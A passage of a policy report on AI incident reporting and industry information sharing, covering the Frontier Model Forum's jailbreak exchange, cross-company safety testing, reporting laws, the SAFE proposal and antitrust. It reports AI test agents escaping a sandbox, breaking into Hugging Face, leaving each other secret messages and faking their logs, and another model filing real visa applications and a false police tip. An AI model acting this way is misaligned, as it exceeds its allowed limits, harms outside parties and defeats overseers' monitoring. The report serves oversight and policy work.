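The agreement also limits how members may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. They include improving safeguards, building evaluations and creating training data to fix known safety gaps. These limits resemble the UK lenders' rule against using shared records to poach customers, but the lenders also publish their procedures for audits and complaints.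 The Forum has not said how it would catch a member that broke the rules.

Two of the permitted uses conflict. Training a model on a shared set of jailbreaks contaminates any test built from that set, unless the Forum reserves some of the jailbreaks for testing.

The Forum also argues that sharing information with other members should not trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, because companies would then share less. It would leave near misses and other minor events to voluntary sharing and require reports only for precisely defined incidents. Aviation's experience supports the first point, since pilots report more freely to NASA than they would to the FAA. But the Forum's members would file the compulsory reports, so they have an obvious interest in defining incidents narrowly.

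### What members have exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and "jailbreak repositories". A company can run another member's jailbreaks against its own model to see which ones also work on it.

The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for questions about biology and cybersecurity that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. These datasets are a small step towards a shared evaluation corpus. By May, the Forum was reporting "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

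The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page summarises the agreement but does not include its text, and the Forum has not disclosed the volume or results of the exchange. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many jailbreaks members have exchanged, whether all six contribute, or whether a company that shares nothing still receives everything. The improvements might be substantial, but the only evidence for them is a statement from the Forum, which its members fund.

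The Forum has good reason to keep the prompts themselves secret, because publishing them would help attackers, but this reason does not apply to totals. NASA publishes how many safety reports it receives each month, and Vivli counts the requests it approves and denies. The Forum could similarly publish how many vulnerabilities members share each quarter, what proportion also work on another member's model, and how long a fix usually takes. The proportion that work on another member's model would be especially useful for judging whether a wider pool is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues found that models differed widely in how often they obeyed malicious instructions, so one company's vulnerability may not matter much to another.

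### Cooperation against distillation

The best-known use of the exchange concerns distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is about outsiders who covertly distill another developer's model, usually in breach of its terms. It warns that the student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

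In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. The Forum has not disclosed which signals they exchanged or how many attempts they stopped. Under the agreement's "threats" category, the signals could include a suspected copier's identity, its methods, or technical traces that link its accounts.

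Suppose a copier collects 90,000 answers by sending 30,000 requests to each of three developers from many accounts. If each developer investigates only when a group of linked accounts passes 50,000 requests, none of them will investigate. If they share a payment detail that the accounts have in common, they can count all 90,000 requests together.

But innocent customers can behave in much the same way. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each common distillation method also has benign uses. A researcher who asks for thousands of worked solutions may just be studying how models reason. If one company wrongly flags that researcher and the others act on the flag, the researcher could lose access to all three companies' models. US borrowers have a legal right to see and dispute what lenders report about them, but the Forum's accounts of its exchange do not mention anything similar for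 customers. Members could limit the damage by treating another company's flag only as a reason to check their own records.

Distillation is also an unusually easy subject for rivals to cooperate on. A company that reports a copier is accusing someone else, not admitting a fault as it would be if it reported a failure of its own agent. Stopping copiers also protects the companies' sales. The safety argument is reasonable, but this cooperation is only weak evidence that the same companies would share embarrassing incidents.

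### What Meserole told Congress

Sharing information about copiers carries a legal risk, because the copiers may be competitors. If three leading companies jointly cut off a rival, they could appear to be protecting their market. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in written testimony on 4 June 2026 that effective sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allow (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). A footnote in the full written version, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), adds that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

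Meserole also asked for clarity about when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give to government agencies. Congress answered that question for aviation by barring the FAA from disclosing certain voluntary reports.

In its testimony, the Forum did not call for a particular law, because it has a policy against lobbying. It advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, arguing that building on trusted relationships would be faster. The Forum has an interest in this advice because it runs one of those channels, but the advice is still plausible, given how long ASIAS took to get its members to agree to link their records.

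Some members seem less worried about the law than others. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google. The two positions are compatible, because a company can believe its conduct is legal and still want a regulator to confirm it. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, covered later with antitrust law, would protect some of this sharing.

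### Who is outside the exchange

Meserole still counted six members in June 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists no announcement of a new member since Amazon and Meta joined. SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), DeepSeek and many smaller developers are therefore not members, and neither are deployers of the members' models, such as banks and hospitals.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists conditions that small companies would struggle to meet. A member must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publish guidelines for managing their risks, have a safety review that can delay a release, and commit to at least three years of financial support. These conditions are sensible for a group that exchanges dangerous material, and they help keep out free riders. But a small developer with few security staff may have the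 most to gain from knowing which attacks work.

The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. The Forum could help deployers without giving them the attack prompts. For example, it could warn them that a type of attack works on agents with email access and suggest a temporary fix. ASRS alerts work in a similar way.

### Testing each other's models

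In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published the results that August. This did not require either company to hand over logs or incident reports. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface and compared them with the four models then powering ChatGPT. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

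OpenAI's half of the exercise found different strengths in each company's models.

| What OpenAI tested | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicts with them | Best results | o3 slightly behind, others further behind |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Generally weaker than o3 and o4-mini | o3 and o4-mini generally stronger |
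| Avoiding false statements on hard factual questions | Refused to answer up to 70% of the time | o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more false statements |
| Avoiding scheming (deceptively pursuing a hidden goal) | Sonnet 4 among the best; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on | o3 among the best; o4-mini weak |

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic's tests found no serious misalignment in any of the models. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. The o4-mini results show the value of a second set of tests, since the model did well on OpenAI's own jailbreak tests but Anthropic's tests exposed a weakness.

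OpenAI cautions against using the exercise to rank the models. Its testers knew their own company's models better than Anthropic's, and the automated graders made mistakes. In one jailbreak test, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI accounted for grading errors. In the test of conflicting instructions, the testers reused attacks on Claude that people had found by probing particular OpenAI models. Claude may have scored high there partly because nobody had searched for its own weak points.

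The tests were also deliberately difficult, so their failure rates do not measure how often the systems fail in ordinary use. The companies had relaxed some safeguards, so the systems they tested differed slightly from the ones customers used. The results also became outdated quickly, because OpenAI launched GPT-5 before publishing them.

OpenAI concluded that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities. That is reassuring about OpenAI's internal testing, but also suggests that the exercise uncovered few surprises. The clearest benefit came from some of Anthropic's scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, which covered situations that OpenAI had not prioritised in its own tests.

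Cross-testing produced public results, which the Forum's exchange has not. It also avoids most of the privacy problem, because the testers write the prompts. But, as with AILuminate, a company could train on the prompts it receives before the next round. The work also grows quickly with the number of companies, from two sets of tests for two companies to 30 for six companies that all test each other. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but thought more standardisation would help.

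### The standards body planned in 2026

Broader cooperation may follow. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in September 2026 that the three companies had been discussing a body to set industry standards. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

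The planned body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA (a separate plan from the Linux Foundation's SAFE). Its model is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, as Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration.

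*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, gives the most detailed description of SAFA. SAFA would support outside testing before models are released, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the US government centre that already tests some models. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, and some feared that the standards would become a barrier to competitors.

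None of these plans amounts to a data pool, but common rules for incident reports could remove one of the main obstacles to one if they required activity logs and usage counts in a standard format. A custodian would also have to receive and combine the reports, and the companies have not said who that would be. 李 quotes someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

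## AI incident databases, mandatory reports and the SAFE proposal

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Existing reporting rules barely covered this failure, and the three companies' plan for common rules emerged two months later.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks so that it could measure how good they were at hacking. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated group of computers whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in this service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned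 that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports on a later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups. Agents had left each other secret messages on a message board inside OpenAI's systems. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a problem for any data pool that treats such logs as reliable evidence.

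Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. According to Flores's timeline on CircleID, OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It also told law enforcement and other authorities, and let METR and Redwood investigate.

However, OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. The public therefore learned much more about what the agents did than about why OpenAI failed to stop them sooner.

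### What governments require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a state hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

According to KQED, the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local reports that dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model can also count. The faked logs look like deception, but the agents faked them during an evaluation.

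Some exclusion is reasonable because testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, and companies might test less if they had to report every success. But that reason no longer applies once the agents have left the test and attacked somebody else. The law could exclude what a model does inside a test and still require companies to report the damage it does outside.

Even when an incident must be reported, the state would learn little about it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a US law firm, lists the required contents as the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. These details are not enough to recreate the incident as a test. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but other developers are not among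 the listed recipients.

The California law also requires the office to set up a way for members of the public to report incidents. Public reports could help when a victim like Hugging Face knows about an attack before the developer does. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

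New York and Illinois will have similar laws from the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that both shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California, which no breakout so far has clearly met. Shorter deadlines achieve little if the definition leaves out the incidents that happen. California already has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

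The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to its AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the breach, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

Whether OpenAI had to report the breach is disputed. Fischer and Presta note that the Act's definition of a serious incident refers to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, which arguably leaves out the breach. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI's report led to an investigation, which may discourage other companies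 from reporting when they doubt they have a duty to.

The US has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, but Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that some older rules can apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. These rules apply to any company that suffers a breach, so the victim of a rogue agent could have a clearer duty to report than the company running the agent.

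### What a database of news reports can catch

Because so little reporting is compulsory, most of what the public knows about AI failures comes from the press. Press coverage is also the source of most of the material in the few independent incident databases, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports at an early count, covering a smaller number of incidents because several articles often describe the same event.

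The database is open to everyone, and no company can veto an entry. But it focuses on tangible harm from deployed systems and does not track vulnerabilities or near misses. If OpenAI had stopped its agents inside its own network, the database would probably have had nothing to record, although other developers could have learned almost as much from the escape.

The press also depends heavily on what companies disclose and when. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Mission Local describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, an incident that became public only when Reuters reported it. The number of known breakouts therefore rose in summer 2026 partly because more people were looking for them. Abraham and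 colleagues found a similar weakness in the database's counts of driverless-car incidents.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine incident reporting systems, deals with some of this by defining incidents more broadly, to include near misses as well as events that caused harm. It also found that experts had not agreed on a definition by July 2025. Without a shared definition, one member of a pool might report every near miss while another reports only injuries, and the first would look more dangerous.

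### The US task force's reporting process

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). When that form failed to load, the model found the real one on a government website and used it instead. The department processed none of the applications.

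The Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, responded by telling all AI companies to report and fix such incidents. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties.

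According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It gave Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, the job of building a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and discussed no new laws or rules. The meeting started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI.

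The next day, the US agencies NIST (technical standards), NSA (intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity) published the main official document on reporting, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to deployers.

The document defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on the task, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

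The Hugging Face breach fits this definition because OpenAI had told its agents to hack but not to leave the sandbox. Their escape would have counted even if they had never attacked another company. This definition is much better than California's for learning about agents, because two identical escapes count equally even if only one hurts someone.

It still leaves out a lot that would be useful in a pool. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they don't count them as a control incident. Of the 108 tests that Wang and colleagues built from public reports, 43 involved agents obeying instructions in untrusted content. Michael's system is also supposed to cover jailbreaks, so it might fill part of this gap.

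The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer explains that the guidance also calls for companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause, and provides channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Such detailed records would be far more useful for building tests than the short reports California requires.

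It is unclear what companies would get in return. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes a 12 November meeting where Michael reported progress on national standards for reporting AI safety incidents. Officials also discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences.

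Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* goes much further, describing a recommendation that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for 12 months if AI companies voluntarily report critical incidents. Emergent is a software vendor, and its article gives inconsistent dates for the meeting, so its account deserves less weight than the one from Reuters. Even if the account is accurate, a recommendation to federal agencies would not stop a private lawsuit or a state investigation.

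### What SAFE proposes

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the closest current proposal to a shared incident corpus. It would give companies a place to learn from each other's failures, since a report to the federal government does not automatically reach other companies.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) released the draft for comment on 4 August. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat drafted it with other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations. Hugging Face helped write the rules only weeks after the breach.

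The draft covers AI security incidents and near misses, for both open and proprietary systems. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records of them. The draft invites AI developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and infrastructure operators to take part, a much broader group than in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange.

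According to Cybersecurity Dive, a company would have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. Publication would be subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. Those constraints are reasonable, but a company's lawyers could use them to delay a report for a long time unless someone else decides when they apply.

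Reviewers would then examine everything that might have contributed to the failure, including the model and its safeguards, tools, monitoring and human operators. The aim is to find failures that recur across companies. The proposal calls for independent governance by representatives of different groups, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings.

SAFE could also publish reusable tests, detection rules, recommended configurations and policies that software can apply automatically. For the Hugging Face breach, for example, engineers could use OpenAI's records to build a dummy sandbox whose package service has a similar flaw, and put a fake answer file on a simulated outside server. They could then give an agent in the sandbox an ordinary hacking task and record whether it gets out. SAFE would collect the details of OpenAI's infrastructure that Wang and colleagues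 lacked when they rebuilt the breach.

The same material could produce a test of the sandbox itself. An engineer would try to get from the package service to the internet and check whether the monitors raise an alarm. Publishing an agent test risks contamination, but a company that changes its network to pass a published sandbox test has fixed the flaw the test was meant to detect. SAFE could therefore publish its sandbox tests once the affected companies have fixed the flaw, and keep some of its agent tests secret.

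The Linux Foundation's announcement does not mention exposure data, so SAFE might show that a type of failure recurs but not whether a fix has made it rarer.

### How SAFE would have handled the breach

The table compares how each scheme would apply to a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

| Scheme | What it covers | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report | Does it cover the breach? |
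|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mainly death, injury and catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk to life | State emergency office | No, according to the state |
| New York and Illinois laws, from 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay | AI Office | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it |
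| US agencies' key practices | Control incidents and near misses | Not binding | NIST, NSA and CISA | Yes, but voluntary |
| SAFE draft | AI security incidents and near misses | Four business days | The exchange | Yes, for members |

SAFE's deadlines would not have made much difference in July. If the four business days had started when Hugging Face announced the breach on Thursday 16 July, they would have ended on 22 July, a day after OpenAI identified itself. Hugging Face also told the public immediately, well within the 72 hours allowed for notifying customers.

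An exchange might have helped more in the days when Hugging Face knew that agents had attacked it but OpenAI did not know the agents were its own. SAFE could have sent the times and technical traces of the attack to every member and asked them to check their logs. The NTSB similarly recommended that the FAA tell helicopter operators when they have been involved in a near miss. Such an alert works only if the developer is a member, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when it published the draft, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

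Reporting could have helped most even earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes a months-long breakout by OpenAI's agents before the hack. If OpenAI had reported the irregular activity it noticed in May, other members could have checked their own sandboxes, and Hugging Face might have been better prepared. But OpenAI would first have had to recognise the activity as a near miss, and the evidence does not show whether it could have done so in May.

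SAFE also cannot offer the kind of immunity the FAA gives pilots. Existing legal obligations would still apply under the proposal, so a regulator or court that could already demand a company's records could probably still do so.

Besides a public institution in NASA's role, Accascina wants countries outside the leading AI markets to take part from the pilot stage, because the first participants will decide what counts as an incident. Accascina cites ICANN as a comparison. ICANN coordinates internet addresses, and it took roughly 20 years to gain the international legitimacy it lacked at the start. Under the proposal, the company whose system failed could correct errors and point out risks in a planned publication, but could not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. That rule would be valuable for any AI pool, because a company can easily mistake its own embarrassment for danger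 to the public.

Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reports that the foundation took over from Nvidia when the alliance was just over a month old, so that no single vendor would steer it. SAFE is still a proposal, with no launch date and no way to file a report. OpenAI and Anthropic do support Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, which coordinates fixes for flaws in open-source software. They are evidently willing to work with the foundation on security flaws in other people's software, but may be less willing to report flaws in their own.

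### GovAI's recommendations

Zaheed Kara's September 2026 paper for the research organisation GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, uses the breach to argue for stronger laws. The table compares the paper's seven recommendations with what happened.

| Recommendation | What happened in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, well before the attack |
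| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | California's law excluded the evaluation |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI set limits on what the investigators could examine |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Agents faked parts of their logs |
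| Encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbors | OpenAI disclosed the breach and now faces official investigations |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies follow them, and share the lessons | EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely |

The first two recommendations need to go together. California's rules would have covered the breach only if the state had both removed its exclusion for evaluations and added near misses, because the breach did not meet the test of death, injury or catastrophic harm.

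GovAI's last recommendation, that regulators ensure lessons reach the whole industry, matters most for a data pool, because only the regulator learns from reports it keeps to itself. Regulators could share these lessons by removing identifying details from the reports and sending them to an exchange like SAFE. Companies outside the exchange would then contribute to it indirectly. This would deal with the free-rider problem better than SAFE can alone, because the largest developers could not keep their failures out of the pool by declining to join.

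Independent investigation would be the most expensive recommendation, so it makes sense to reserve it for serious cases, as GovAI does. Better attribution is probably the cheapest. If developers labeled their test agents' network traffic as theirs, a victim could often tell whom to contact. An agent trying to hide might remove the label, so the developer would have to attach it at a point in the network that the agent cannot control.

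### The case against wider duties

California's emergency office says SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a poor reason to leave out the Hugging Face breach, but a fair objection to making every near miss reportable. The US agencies advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses. If every near miss were reportable, a developer running two million agent sessions a month, of which one in 10,000 gets past a minor control, would have to file 200 reports a month.

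NASA handles over 10,000 aviation reports a month, so volume alone should not rule out a wider reporting duty, though NASA has had decades of practice at sorting reports. The US agencies list severity scores for control incidents as future work, so regulators do not yet have an agreed way to separate trivial cases from the rest. They could start with events in which an agent reaches a system that its operator does not own, and near misses in which only the last barrier stopped the agent.

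Requiring companies to report what they discover also gives them a reason not to look for incidents. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. That timing could still meet a 15-day deadline, because the deadline runs from discovery. A company that monitored its agents less carefully might never discover such a tip, and so would have nothing to report. Any wider duty should therefore also require companies to monitor their agents and keep the logs, or it will penalise those that monitor most carefully.

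Hoefer shares McGregor's worry about lawsuits and adds that regulators and prosecutors could use a candid report against the company. Companies might comply with a broad duty to report by sending vague reports that their lawyers have cleaned up. GovAI's proposed safe harbors are meant to prevent this, but lawmakers would have to decide how far to protect a company whose agents have harmed someone else. They could protect the report but not the underlying logs, so that a victim could still use the logs to prove a case.

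Overlapping reporting duties could also waste effort, since a developer might have to report the same incident in different formats to three states, the EU and the US federal government. The California Legislature anticipated this and allowed the state's emergency office to recognise federal reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to the state's own, or stricter, though no such federal rules exist yet.

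Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that House Democrats want new rules after the summer's hacks, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws. Stronger enforcement would not have helped much here because, as Merken and Scarcella explain, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

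OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, but has since called for strengthening SB 53. This suggests that at least one large developer thinks it can tolerate a wider duty, though the burden would be heavier for small companies.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, are concerned that laws aimed at the largest developers miss much of the risk. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model has no logs of what it does on other people's machines, and the person running it may be the attacker. Matias and Zhang therefore call for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents. Such a system would need reports from victims and security researchers because it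 could not rely on developers or users to submit them.

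## Antitrust law and the 2026 bill to protect AI security collaboration

Under a scheme like SAFE, competing companies would regularly share information about their products. Antitrust law (competition law in Europe) limits what rivals may agree on and what they may tell each other. It allows some data pools, since lenders and carmakers run them openly, but a badly designed pool can break the law.

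### When sharing becomes illegal

The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts apply it in two ways. Agreements to fix prices, restrict output or divide up a market are normally illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to good intentions or useful results. For most other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason" and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

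A court would usually judge a data pool under the rule of reason. Felstead thinks that most safety collaboration, including sharing incident reports and testing each other's models, would probably survive that review. But defending a case is expensive, and the Department of Justice (DOJ), the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring one. A private plaintiff who wins can usually collect three times the actual loss.

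Sharing data is most dangerous when it helps rivals stop competing. Suppose three developers secretly agree to keep their prices high. Each is tempted to win business with a quiet discount. If all three can see each other's weekly usage, the discount will soon appear as a jump in one company's sessions, and the others can retaliate, so nobody gains much by offering it. Felstead notes that sharing sensitive information can have this kind of effect even without a formal agreement.

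The table lists the features of a pool that matter most.

| Feature | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How a system failed | Prices, costs, customers or release plans |
| Age | Past events | Current figures or future plans |
| Detail | Totals for the whole group | Figures for each company |
| Source | Members cannot tell who sent a record | Every record names its contributor |
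| Membership | Any qualifying company, on equal terms | A few leading companies |

A court has to consider these features together. If a report about a security flaw is recent and names the company, both facts count against it, but the other members may need exactly that information to protect their customers.

### Incident reports, test questions and usage logs

An incident report carries little antitrust risk if it contains only technical facts. Suppose an agent followed instructions hidden in an email and sent out a customer's files. Rivals who read the report would learn about the weakness and how to fix it, which wouldn't help them decide what to charge. The risk rises if the report also names the customer or mentions that the fault will delay the company's next model until March. The custodian can usually delete such details without making the report less useful for testing.

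A shared set of test questions is safer still, because the questions contain no information about any member's business. The legal risk comes from agreements about how to act on the scores. If members promised each other not to release a model that failed, a court could treat that as an agreement to restrict output. Each member should therefore decide alone how to respond to a bad result.

Usage logs are the hardest data to pool. Their text can reveal who a company's customers are and what they use AI for. Even session counts are close to sales figures, but a pool needs them to calculate incident rates.

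The custodian could collect the counts privately and publish only rates, some months later. It would have to check whether members could work out the counts from what it published. If it published 40 incidents for one company and a rate of two per million sessions, anyone could calculate that the company had 20 million sessions. If it published a total of 50 million sessions for a pool of two companies, the one with 30 million would know that its rival had the other 20 million. PARTS reduces this problem by requiring at least three companies for each type of vehicle it reports on.

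### The ruling on a Spanish credit register

The most useful precedent is the European Court of Justice's *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006), about a credit bureau. In May 1998 Asnef-Equifax asked the Spanish authorities for permission to run a register of borrowers for banks and other lenders. The register would record each borrower's identity, economic activity, and problems such as bankruptcy.

Spain's competition tribunal approved the register in November 1999 for five years, against the advice of another competition body. The tribunal required that any financial institution be able to use the register on equal terms for a fee, and that the register not reveal which lender was behind a record. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, challenged the approval and won in a Spanish court, which decided that the register restricted competition. On appeal, Spain's Supreme Court asked the European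 judges how to interpret EU law.

They answered that such a register does not, in principle, restrict competition if

- the market is not highly concentrated,
- users cannot identify the lenders, and
- all lenders can get access on terms that do not discriminate, either on paper or in practice.

The judges also thought such a register could increase competition by making loans cheaper for reliable borrowers, helping them switch banks, and helping new lenders enter the market.

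A pool run by the leading AI developers would have difficulty meeting the condition on concentration, since few companies build the most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange, with six members and demanding entry conditions, might also have difficulty meeting the condition on access, though keeping dangerous material away from careless companies is a reasonable ground for selecting members. A pool that failed a condition could still be legal in the EU. A court would have to examine the pool's actual effects, and could allow a restriction that benefited consumers overall, even if some gained nothing.

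Deployers are in a better position because a pool of several hundred banks or hospitals that use AI would probably operate in a less concentrated market, and it could follow the Spanish register, which identified borrowers but hid the lenders. An AI pool could likewise identify the model that failed and hide the company that was using it. Other deployers would learn which model to check without learning what a particular rival is doing with AI.

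Hiding names works less well among developers. With only six members, a description of an unusual tool or a release date could identify the source.

### What US law already allows

Cybersecurity experts faced the same problem in 2014, when the DOJ and the FTC found that lawyers' warnings about antitrust were making some companies reluctant to share information about cyberattacks. The agencies responded with a joint statement that antitrust law should not hinder legitimate sharing. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, in which Schnabel and Crane argue for the 2026 bill, says that companies remained uncertain even after the statement.

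Congress followed with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other deal with a cyber threat. This exemption probably covers the technical traces that the agents left when they attacked Hugging Face. It would not cover a finding that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because that is not a threat to a computer system.

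The 2015 Act is also temporary. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the American Bankers Association and 12 other groups were urging Congress to extend it before a 30 September 2025 deadline. Any pool that relies on the exemption needs to confirm that it is still in force and plan for what happens to the pool's data if it lapses.

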